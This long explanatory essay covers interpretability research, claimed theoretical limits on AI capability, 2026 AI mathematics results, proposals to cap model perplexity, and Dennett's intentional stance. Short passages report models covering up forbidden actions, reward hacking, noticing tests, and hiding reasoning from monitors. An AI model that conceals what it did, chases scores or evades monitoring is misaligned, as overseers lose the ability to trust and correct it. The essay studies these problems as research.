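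The average output of a single neuron can be calculated without running it. Suppose its two weights are 3 and 4, and its inputs are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. The weighted sum then also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the neuron replaces negative sums with zero, a textbook formula gives its average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating that average from 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.3.

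Later layers are harder, because the neurons' outputs no longer follow a bell curve and depend on one another. Wu and colleagues describe them with quantities called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order ones measure how much each output varies and how pairs of outputs vary together. Higher orders measure how far the outputs depart from a bell curve. In outline, the method has four steps:

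1. Choose the highest order K to track, and write down the cumulants of the inputs.
2. When the network multiplies by its weights, apply the standard rule for how multiplication changes cumulants.
3. When the values pass through the neurons, approximate the neuron's function with polynomials and use them to estimate the new cumulants, leaving out most terms above order K.
4. Continue to the last layer and read off the average output.

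This works for wide networks because each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its sum approximately follows a bell curve. The average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons in a layer. With K = 3, doubling the width cuts the error by a factor of eight.

The tests used networks 256 neurons wide. With two hidden layers, sampling would have needed about 1,000 times as much computing to match the accuracy of the method's best versions. With four, it would have needed 10 to 100 times as much. With eight, the method's most detailed setting, K = 4, did worse than sampling.

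The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With the compute needed for about 5,700 runs, sampling will almost certainly miss an event that happens once in 570,000 runs. The new method estimated such probabilities with a typical error of under 30%. It would be very useful to a developer concerned about rare, disastrous outputs if it worked on a finished model.

There is no evidence yet that the method works on trained networks, because the main tests used only untrained networks with random weights. Training gives the weights structure, which the method's guarantees don't cover. Wu and colleagues did use their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the trained network's weights soon stopped being random. They suggest treating trained weights as a structured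 part plus a random part, and leave the details to future work.

The project is motivated by a much broader conjecture, which Eric Neyman and colleagues posed in 2025. They conjectured that for any way of estimating a network's behaviour, some method that reasons from the network's mechanism does at least as well, provided it also has the training history or whatever other process selected the weights. Wu and colleagues call this bold. If it is true, someone could estimate how often one chess network would beat another without having them play any games.

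Even a proof of the conjecture wouldn't make networks readable, because a layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants, far too many for a person to take in. If the conjecture is true, a computer could predict a network's behavior by working through its weights. That would be enough for an engineer who wants to know how often a model fails, but much less useful for understanding why it fails.

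### What a single neuron does

Researchers who study large trained models have mostly aimed at readable accounts, and for years they thought that individual neurons were the wrong units to study. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained second networks, such as crosscoders, to separate the concepts.

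In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original circuit, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. On a second look, no later neuron combined those dog neurons to recover the car feature.

Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model with 32 billion weights, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that seem to mix several jobs turn out to have developed from one idea. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

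In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Newer models, better tools and a different idea of what counts as one job each account for some of the difference. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one job or three is a matter of judgement. Cammarata calls the figures preliminary and warns against taking a single score too seriously.

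In November, Anthropic published a partly similar result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what makes it fire. One neuron in a version of Meta's Llama adds "John" both for prompts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for unrelated prompts about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, since a neuron could add unrelated concepts at different times without ever adding both at once. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

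Explaining what a model does takes more than a label for every neuron. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, comes closer to such an explanation. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights, which sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so most of the neurons seem to hardly matter at any given moment.

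They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron they studied does. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A harder test was to switch the neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and then put back the values the description implied. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Few descriptions of a large model's parts come with such a measurement, and the result is impressive, but it applies to individual neurons. If someone replaced every neuron with its description at once, the remaining errors might average out, or they might build up from layer to layer, as they do in the proofs for small networks.

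The number of neurons needed is also a problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Goodfire, the little-known group inneratom-ai (2026) reported measurements on 23 open models. Allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss, the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group also noted that Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active part of their model untouched. Counting that part, the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

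If each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect description of fifteen words, a person reading at 238 words per minute would need about 300 hours to read the account of a single token. Clean neurons would make a particular question much easier to investigate, because a researcher could follow the few that matter to it, but they wouldn't by themselves make an account of the whole model short enough to learn.

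### The missing measurement

The networks in these studies range from a few thousand weights to tens of billions, and the researchers measure quite different things.

| Work | Network | Weights | Trained? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | Picks the largest of four numbers | About 8,300 | Yes | Guaranteed accuracy of 95.3%; true accuracy 99.92% |
| *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* | Writes short stories | 33 million | Yes | No useful guarantee for the whole model |
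| Wu and colleagues | Four hidden layers of 256 neurons | About 330,000 | No | 10 to 100 times less computing than sampling for the same error |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | Yes | About 90% of neurons have one main job; no error for the model's behaviour |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | Yes | Descriptions repair 73% of the repairable damage, for individual neurons |

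The strictest result is for a network about four million times smaller than the one that Tigges and colleagues studied. One way to extend such results to larger models would be to show that a big model does a task in the same way as a small one, and then explain the small one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a test for whether two models use the same method, without knowing what that method is. The test generates variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task, then checks whether the internal values of one model's variants are as similar to those of the other model's variants as they are to one another.

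Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks they had built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some of these networks sorted the list and others looked for duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, but only 0.01 against the duplicate-finders. The test also suggested that Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights use the same method to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Completing such sentences is only one of the vast number of narrow tasks involved in predicting ordinary text. Sun and Toneva add that the field still has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, since several algorithms can fit the same circuit.

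An account of a large trained model would settle much of this if its error were measured. Researchers would write down what the model's parts do and how they connect, then make no further changes. A program would use the account, without the weights, to predict the model's probabilities on passages that nobody had consulted while writing it. Suppose the model averages 2 bits of surprise per token. If the account averaged 2.1 bits and its probabilities closely followed the model's, including on strange prompts and on the model's mistakes, it would have captured most of what the model does. If it averaged 6 bits, it would have missed most of the computation. The researchers would also have to report the account's length and compare it with an ordinary small network of the same size, because the account might itself be just another opaque model.

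At least one leading team, Anthropic's interpretability group, has turned to more urgent work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the group had historically aimed to understand networks fully, but over the past year had moved towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and some have tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do, so the team wants to catch and explain particular incidents. That requires a reliable answer about one incident, which may come long before an account of the whole model.

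## Whether the limits keep AI below superhuman ability

A contest or an exam can show how good a model is at something without an account of the whole model. Some people nevertheless think the known limits of neural networks already show that AI won't surpass us. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) calls deep networks "poor candidates" for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical agent that would far outdo the most gifted people, because they have many limitations. Sublime attributes the danger to these limitations, to how people use the systems and to the lack of regulation.

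AlphaZero relies on a neural network and plays Go better than any person, so any limit that applies to all neural networks must allow superhuman ability in at least one task. A more careful claim is that limits keep AI below superhuman ability in broad areas such as reasoning and mathematics. A limit supports that claim only if it applies to AI systems as people use them and lies below what the best people can do.

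### What a transformer can't do in one pass

Someone hides a ball under one of five cups and reads out a list of swaps, such as first and third, then second and fifth. A child can find the ball by following it one swap at a time. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is right, a transformer that has to answer immediately can't find the ball for lists of every length.

Depth limits what a transformer can compute, because its input passes through a fixed number of layers, each of which works on every position at the same time. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that such a network, using numbers of realistic precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of threshold units can solve it with the same number of layers however long the input gets. The number of units may grow, but only polynomially,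 for example with the square or cube of the input's length. TC0 still includes addition, multiplication and sorting.

The five-cup game is almost certainly not in TC0. In the 1980s David Barrington showed that tracking the arrangement of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class that contains TC0 and that theorists believe is larger. With four cups, the game is in TC0.

Two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement of the cups, so a network can combine the list in pairs. A thousand swaps become 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. A million swaps take twenty rounds. Each round takes some layers, so a network that works this way has too few layers once the list is long enough. The conjecture implies that no other method would avoid this limit. But a few more layers let a network handle much longer lists. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little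 Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for tasks of this kind. When they trained transformers on such tasks, the depth the networks needed closely matched the theory.

A model can also get around the limit by writing things down. Suppose it writes "cup 2", reads that cups 2 and 5 swap places, and writes "cup 5". Each step needs only the last note and the next swap. Everything the model writes becomes part of its input, so a thousand notes give it a thousand passes through its layers, each building on the one before.

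Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). If the number of notes grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can, under a mild technical assumption, follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, including the cups. If it grows as a polynomial in the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of a feasible problem.

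Today's strongest models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the TC0 limit doesn't apply to them as people use them. It still applies to answers they give immediately, but it concerns the ability to handle lists of every length, so it doesn't predict the length at which a particular model will fail. The limit also isn't obviously below human level, since nobody can glance at a page of a thousand swaps and see where the ball is.

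The positive results have a gap of their own. They show that suitable weights exist, which doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

### A limit that good and bad networks share

A transformer trained on a large part of the internet can write good French, while one with the same architecture but random weights writes noise. The TC0 limit holds for both because the proof covers every setting of the weights, so it can't explain why only the trained one writes French.

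A theorem about a class of networks, like the physicists' limit on heat engines, explains only what the members of that class have in common, which here is that they fail at long cup games when they have to answer at once. The hallucination bound is more informative about particular models because it depends on what their training data left out and how well calibrated they are.

This also weakens arguments that infer a lack of ability from a limit. "It's only a TC0 circuit" and "it's only matrix multiplication" are both true of a single pass of a network that writes French, so neither description rules out that ability.

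### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues made a more ambitious argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They set out to prove that nobody can produce human-like cognition by machine learning in a feasible amount of time, even in ideal conditions. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method and has a perfect supply of examples. The argument runs roughly as follows:

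1. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, such as a question with a sensible reply.
2. From these examples, Ingenia has to find a program of limited length that behaves like a person in new situations. The bar is low, because the program only has to do slightly better than choosing behaviours at random.
3. Suppose a fast method always finds such a program when one exists. Ingenia could then use it on another problem. Given examples from an unknown source, can some short program match the source perfectly, or does every short program do no better than chance? Ingenia would run the method and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If it beat chance, the first answer would be right.
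4. Complexity theorists have shown that this second problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them, and hardly any theorist believes one exists.
5. So Ingenia has no fast method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

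Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. Step 3 allows any source of examples, however awkward, so step 5 shows only that no fast method works for every possible source. Ingenia needs a method for just one source, human behaviour, and a fast method for that could still exist.

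Guerzhoy thinks repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard sources, and accounting for the fact that each learning system learns some patterns more easily than others. Ordinary neural networks, for example, tend to learn simple functions first, which helps if the source is simple in the same way.

A defender could answer that nobody has identified what makes human behaviour easier to learn than the hard cases. That is true, but it leaves open whether learning human behaviour is intractable.

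The low bar in step 2 also weakens the argument. It was meant to strengthen the theorem, since if performing even slightly better than chance is infeasible, so is performing any better than that. But language models already give sensible replies far more often than a program that picks replies at random. Either this part of human behaviour isn't one of the hard sources, or developers have done something the theorem rules out, and the first is much more plausible. Van Rooij and colleagues can still say that conversation is only a small part of cognition, but then they need a reason to think the rest is harder, which the theorem doesn't provide.

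Even a sound proof wouldn't rule out superhuman ability, because a system can be better than people without being like them. AlphaZero, for example, learned Go without seeing any human games.

### Hard in the worst case

Other arguments from hardness also infer that the cases people care about are hard because solving every case is hard. The essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Amazon and Google Brain, uses the example of the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list. The essay says that finding an exact answer for a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifespan of the universe, even on computers millions of times more powerful than today's best.

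A computer can find the shortest route without trying every one. Two hundred cities allow about 2 × 10³⁷² round trips, but in 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues proved that a route through 85,900 points was the shortest possible. The points were places a laser had to visit on a computer chip. *Certification of an Optimal TSP Tour Through 85,900 Cities* (2009) describes the work, which took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

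They never listed the routes. Their method starts with an easier problem in which a route may use half of one road and half of another. A computer can solve this quickly, and because the easier problem also allows every real route, its answer sets a lower limit on the length of the shortest real route. The first answer may be, for example, one loop around Britain and a separate loop around France. The program then adds a rule that every real route obeys: a route must cross the border of any group of cities at least twice, once going in and once coming out. It solves the problem again, finds another violation and adds another rule. Each rule can raise the lower limit. When rules alone don't raise it enough, the program splits the problem into cases, such as routes that use a certain road and routes that don't. Once the lower limit equals the length of a route someone has already found, that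 route must be the shortest.

This is consistent with the theory of hard problems. The travelling-salesman problem is hard because no known method is fast on every map, and someone could construct a map of modest size that is too hard for this method. But real maps and chips have structure that the method can use. The problem becomes easier still if a small error is acceptable. For a map of about 1.9 million towns and cities around the world, researchers have found a route that is provably less than 0.05% longer than the shortest possible.

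Worst-case hardness applies to people as well as machines. The maps that are hard for a route-planning program are also hard for a human planner, who can do less computation. Worst-case hardness therefore doesn't prevent a machine from doing somewhat better than people on ordinary cases.

### What no intelligence can do

Some limits apply to every possible intelligence. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives an example. If all you know about someone's three siblings is that the first is male and the second is female, you can't work out the sex of the third, however clever you are, because the data doesn't contain that information.

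The essay is a reply to a well-known passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence, watching through a webcam, that would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. The essay's author doubts that three frames contain enough information for that. Even if they did, extracting it would take many steps, and a system that knew nothing about light or motion couldn't skip them.

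The author firmly believes that superintelligence is possible despite this limit. A system can do the slow work during training and store the results as concepts it can reuse, as a child who memorises the multiplication table no longer has to add 7 to itself six times. The limit affects how fast a system can learn, but we can infer little from it about how much the system may eventually know.

Chaos sets a limit on prediction that more knowledge barely moves. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, define chaotic systems as those in which uncertainty grows exponentially. In symbols,

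error after time t = initial error × 2^(t/T),

where T is the time it takes the error to double. To take made-up figures, suppose the error doubles every day and a forecast becomes useless when the error is about a thousand times its initial size. The forecast then lasts ten days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend it to twenty days, and instruments a million times more precise to thirty. Quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurement, so at some point even this slow improvement has to stop.

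Heninger and Johnson say weather simulations are useful up to about ten days ahead, after which a forecaster does better by looking up what is normal for the time of year. The true limit for the atmosphere may be further off. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used the weather that followed to correct the starting conditions of GraphCast, Google's forecasting network, and its forecasts then kept some skill beyond 30 days. Their experiment tests the limit but isn't a practical method, because forecasters don't have the later weather when they make a forecast.

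Chaotic systems can still be predictable in some ways. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but it can accurately predict what the game will earn in a year. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of many chaotic systems are predictable and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. They add that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

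They also think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely over a long period. This is only slightly reassuring, because manipulating people doesn't require exact predictions. A swindler can profit without knowing exactly how each victim will react, as long as enough of them pay.

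Heninger and Johnson point out two opposite reasons why an advanced system can have little room to outdo people. People may already be nearly perfect at the task, as in noughts and crosses, or the task may be so hard that nobody can do it well, as in forecasting the weather on a particular day next year. Neither reason applies to mathematics, because people fail to solve many problems that have solutions. Chaos therefore rules out omniscience, but still leaves AI a lot of room to exceed human ability.

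### The record of 2026

In 2026 AI systems moved into some of that room. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the result in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but noted that the earlier human work it rests on hadn't received proper credit.

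A month later Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. If a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows the price of each possible link, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that joins all the towns. The textbook method sorts the links by price and takes each in turn unless it would close a loop, but the sorting makes the running time grow slightly faster than the number of links. A method from the 1990s runs in linear time, meaning in proportion to the number of links, but it makes random choices. The new algorithm runs in linear time without random choices, which settles a question that had been open for decades. In a November post called *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted the three as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".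 The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the researchers checked, simplified and clarified its work.

The result also shows that an AI can do superhuman work within a formal limit. Any algorithm has to read every price, so none can run in less than linear time. Researchers had already achieved linear time with randomized algorithms, but nobody had done it without randomness until the AI did.

On 6 October OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 major open problems and released results on 372. The model fully solved 63% of those 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. At least three of the results were important enough that they might earn a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Each result took,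 on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research of this kind.

A system that settles questions specialists had tried and failed to settle can reasonably be called superhuman, at least on those questions. The same system produced nothing publishable on roughly nine-tenths of the problems it tried, but a superhuman mathematician can still fail most of the time, as human mathematicians do.

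ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles, while the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Since people can solve all the puzzles, even the perfect score shows only that a model has caught up with people. The gap between the two scores shows how much performance depends on the software around a network, which a theorem about the network alone doesn't cover.

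No theorem about what transformers can compute changed between March and November. If someone had used such a theorem in March to explain why models failed at these puzzles, that explanation would no longer have held by the end of the year.

### Measuring how far ahead AI may get

If the known limits won't keep AI at or below human level, people may want to set their own. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the proposal, AI laboratories would agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman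 and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

They favour perplexity as the measure, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had argued for it eight days earlier and published OpenAI's scores, measured on the company's unpublished code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that such scores use natural logarithms, averaged over tokens, so a score of 1 equals about 1.44 bits per token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce the breakthroughs in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities around 0.68 to 0.7.

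A score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right next token a probability of 37%, and a score of 0.76 means 47%. That seemingly tiny difference, along with a lot of later training, apparently separates an early chatbot from a model that can do the work of a research mathematician.

Progress has also been uneven. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries this faster fall may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but adds that OpenAI admits it has little test data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

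A measure of how far AI may exceed people should include a human score, but human performance is awkward to place on this one. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people did worse than quite small language models of the time. On this measure, AI passed people years ago, long before it could prove an interesting theorem. A limit "relative to people" would therefore need separate evidence about what models at each score can do compared with human experts. So far that evidence has come only after models reached those scores. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark on the chart: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

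Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December and published its scores. He called the measure an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it doesn't measure what later training adds. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, give Kaplan's figures, which compare OpenAI's perplexity scores with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that combines many tests of finished models.

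| Model | Log perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text about equally well, but reinforcement learning made o1 and o3 far more capable. A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that a low loss usually guarantees some minimum ability but does not set a maximum. This matches the theory of written reasoning, because a perplexity score measures prediction one token at a time, while much of what o1 and o3 gained came from learning to use many tokens well.

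The second drawback is that laboratories could game the measure. As 机器之心 reports, Kaplan mentions changes to the end of training and to the training objective that would worsen the score without making the finished product worse. Since customers don't pay for low perplexity, a company would lose almost nothing by making these changes. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. The model has infinite perplexity on any text with a Z in it, but could be brilliant in every other way. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

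Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on the first round of training would push laboratories towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to chase scores. Among four recent Claude models that entered later training together, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as perplexity falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or automated monitor to read.

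Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add an index of finished models' abilities, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues share many of the objections. They think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher. They also point out that companies that kept improving their methods under a limit could advance suddenly as soon as it was lifted. They would still adopt the limit, provided a reasonable third party enforced it, because it would allow some extra time and laboratories could amend it later.

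## Whether an explained system stops looking like an agent

A system's abilities don't depend on whether anyone can explain it, but people's impression of it might. In *ELIZA* (1966), Weizenbaum cited the maxim that to explain is to explain away, and wrote that once someone explains a program's workings plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". He described an observer who thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios.

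ELIZA used simple rules to hold typed conversations in English, usually as a psychotherapist. The program scanned each sentence for keywords and used the one with the highest rank. Each keyword had templates for splitting up the sentence and building a reply. In "It seems that you hate me", the program found "you" and "me", kept the text between them and printed "What makes you think I hate you". In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranked "I", so the reply could be "Who in particular are you thinking of". If there was no keyword, the program printed something like "Please go on", or went back to an earlier sentence that contained "my". The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

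Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because patients assume a therapist has the knowledge that the program lacked. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats.

A reader who knows the program's templates can predict where they will fail. The templates copy words regardless of meaning, so "I am a teapot" may get the reply "How long have you been a teapot". The program no longer seems magical once explained, because the explanation shows that it never understood anything. Other explanations don't expose an illusion. For example, learning how an aeroplane works doesn't show that it never left the ground.

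Even so, some people remained impressed by ELIZA. A few of Weizenbaum's subjects were very hard to convince that it wasn't human. When his secretary first tried the program, she asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. Ten years later, Weizenbaum wrote that short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

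These stories don't refute the maxim, because neither involves a user who had studied the templates. But they suggest that it isn't enough to tell people that something is only a computer program.

### Predicting a machine by its goals

The best-known argument that an explained machine can still be worth treating as an agent comes from Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, you use the laws of physics to trace the currents through the circuits. This would work in principle but take far too long, so people mostly use it for breakdowns, such as predicting that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, you work out from the program what the computer will do, assuming that every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, you assume that the computer has information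 about the board and the goal of winning, and you ask what the best move would be.

People had written every line of the best chess programs of 1971, yet the programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. An opponent's best hope was to treat the machine much like an intelligent human player. This approach, called the intentional stance, assumes a good design, so its predictions could be wrong if the program had a weakness, but they came true often enough to be useful.

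Someone who expects explanation to remove agency can reply that Dennett recommended the intentional stance as a last resort, for cases in which "no other sort of prediction of their behavior is manageable". If a better theory made the design stance manageable, someone playing against the system could predict its moves without thinking about goals. For example, a player who has memorised every reply of a noughts-and-crosses program doesn't need to assume that it wants to win.

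Dennett later answered this by separating what is easy to predict from what there is to find. In his 1981 essay *True Believers*, he imagined Martians who know enough physics to predict every particle on Earth. One of them competes with an Earthling to predict what will happen after a woman on the telephone asks her husband to buy wine on his way home. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop outside and someone will get out with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating the path of every particle. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces the passage, in which the Earthling's success "would look like magic" to the Martian.

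If the first shop is closed, the husband will try another, and if there are roadworks, he will take a different street. The particles follow different paths in each case, but the wine still arrives. A Martian who can predict each case but has no concept of goals would miss what the cases have in common. In this story, the wine's arrival seems like magic even to someone with complete physical knowledge, until it is explained in terms of goals.

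Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made the same point using the Game of Life, a grid of cells whose rule and state are fully known. A cell will be on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on now, stays as it is if exactly two are on, and otherwise goes off. Anyone who has this rule and the starting pattern can predict the whole future without error. Mathematicians have proved that patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation, so some enormous pattern plays chess against itself. Dennett cites an estimate of about ten trillion cells for a similar machine, which would fill a screen about three kilometres wide if each cell were a millimetre across.

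The rule of the Game of Life fully explains how a chess-playing pattern in the game works. But to predict one chess move from that rule, an observer would have to update trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who realised that the pattern was playing chess, and could read the moves from the dots, would only have to think about chess. Assuming that the pattern aims for checkmate is therefore still by far the quickest way to predict what it will do.

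Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has found that description, and he thinks goals are real in this sense. His simplest example is a picture of 900 dots with alternating blocks of ten black and ten white. Listing the dots takes 900 bits. If nine dots break the pattern, locating each one takes about ten bits, so describing the blocks and the exceptions together might take 150 bits.

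### Agents and devices

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "agent". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) draws on a 1995 paper in which Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion from a stronger one. Under the weak notion, an agent works autonomously, interacts with other agents, responds promptly to its surroundings and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The stronger notion adds properties such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. The weak notion is mostly about what a system does, so most of it still applies after someone learns how the system works. Applying the stronger notion requires deciding what counts as having a belief.

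Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a system as a device if they give a rule that leads from its inputs to its outputs. They describe it as an agent if they give a goal and assume that the system acts, perhaps imperfectly, to achieve it. If the two kinds of description start with equal odds, then

P(agent given the behaviour) = G / (G + D),

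where G is the probability that the goal descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the mechanical rules together give to it.

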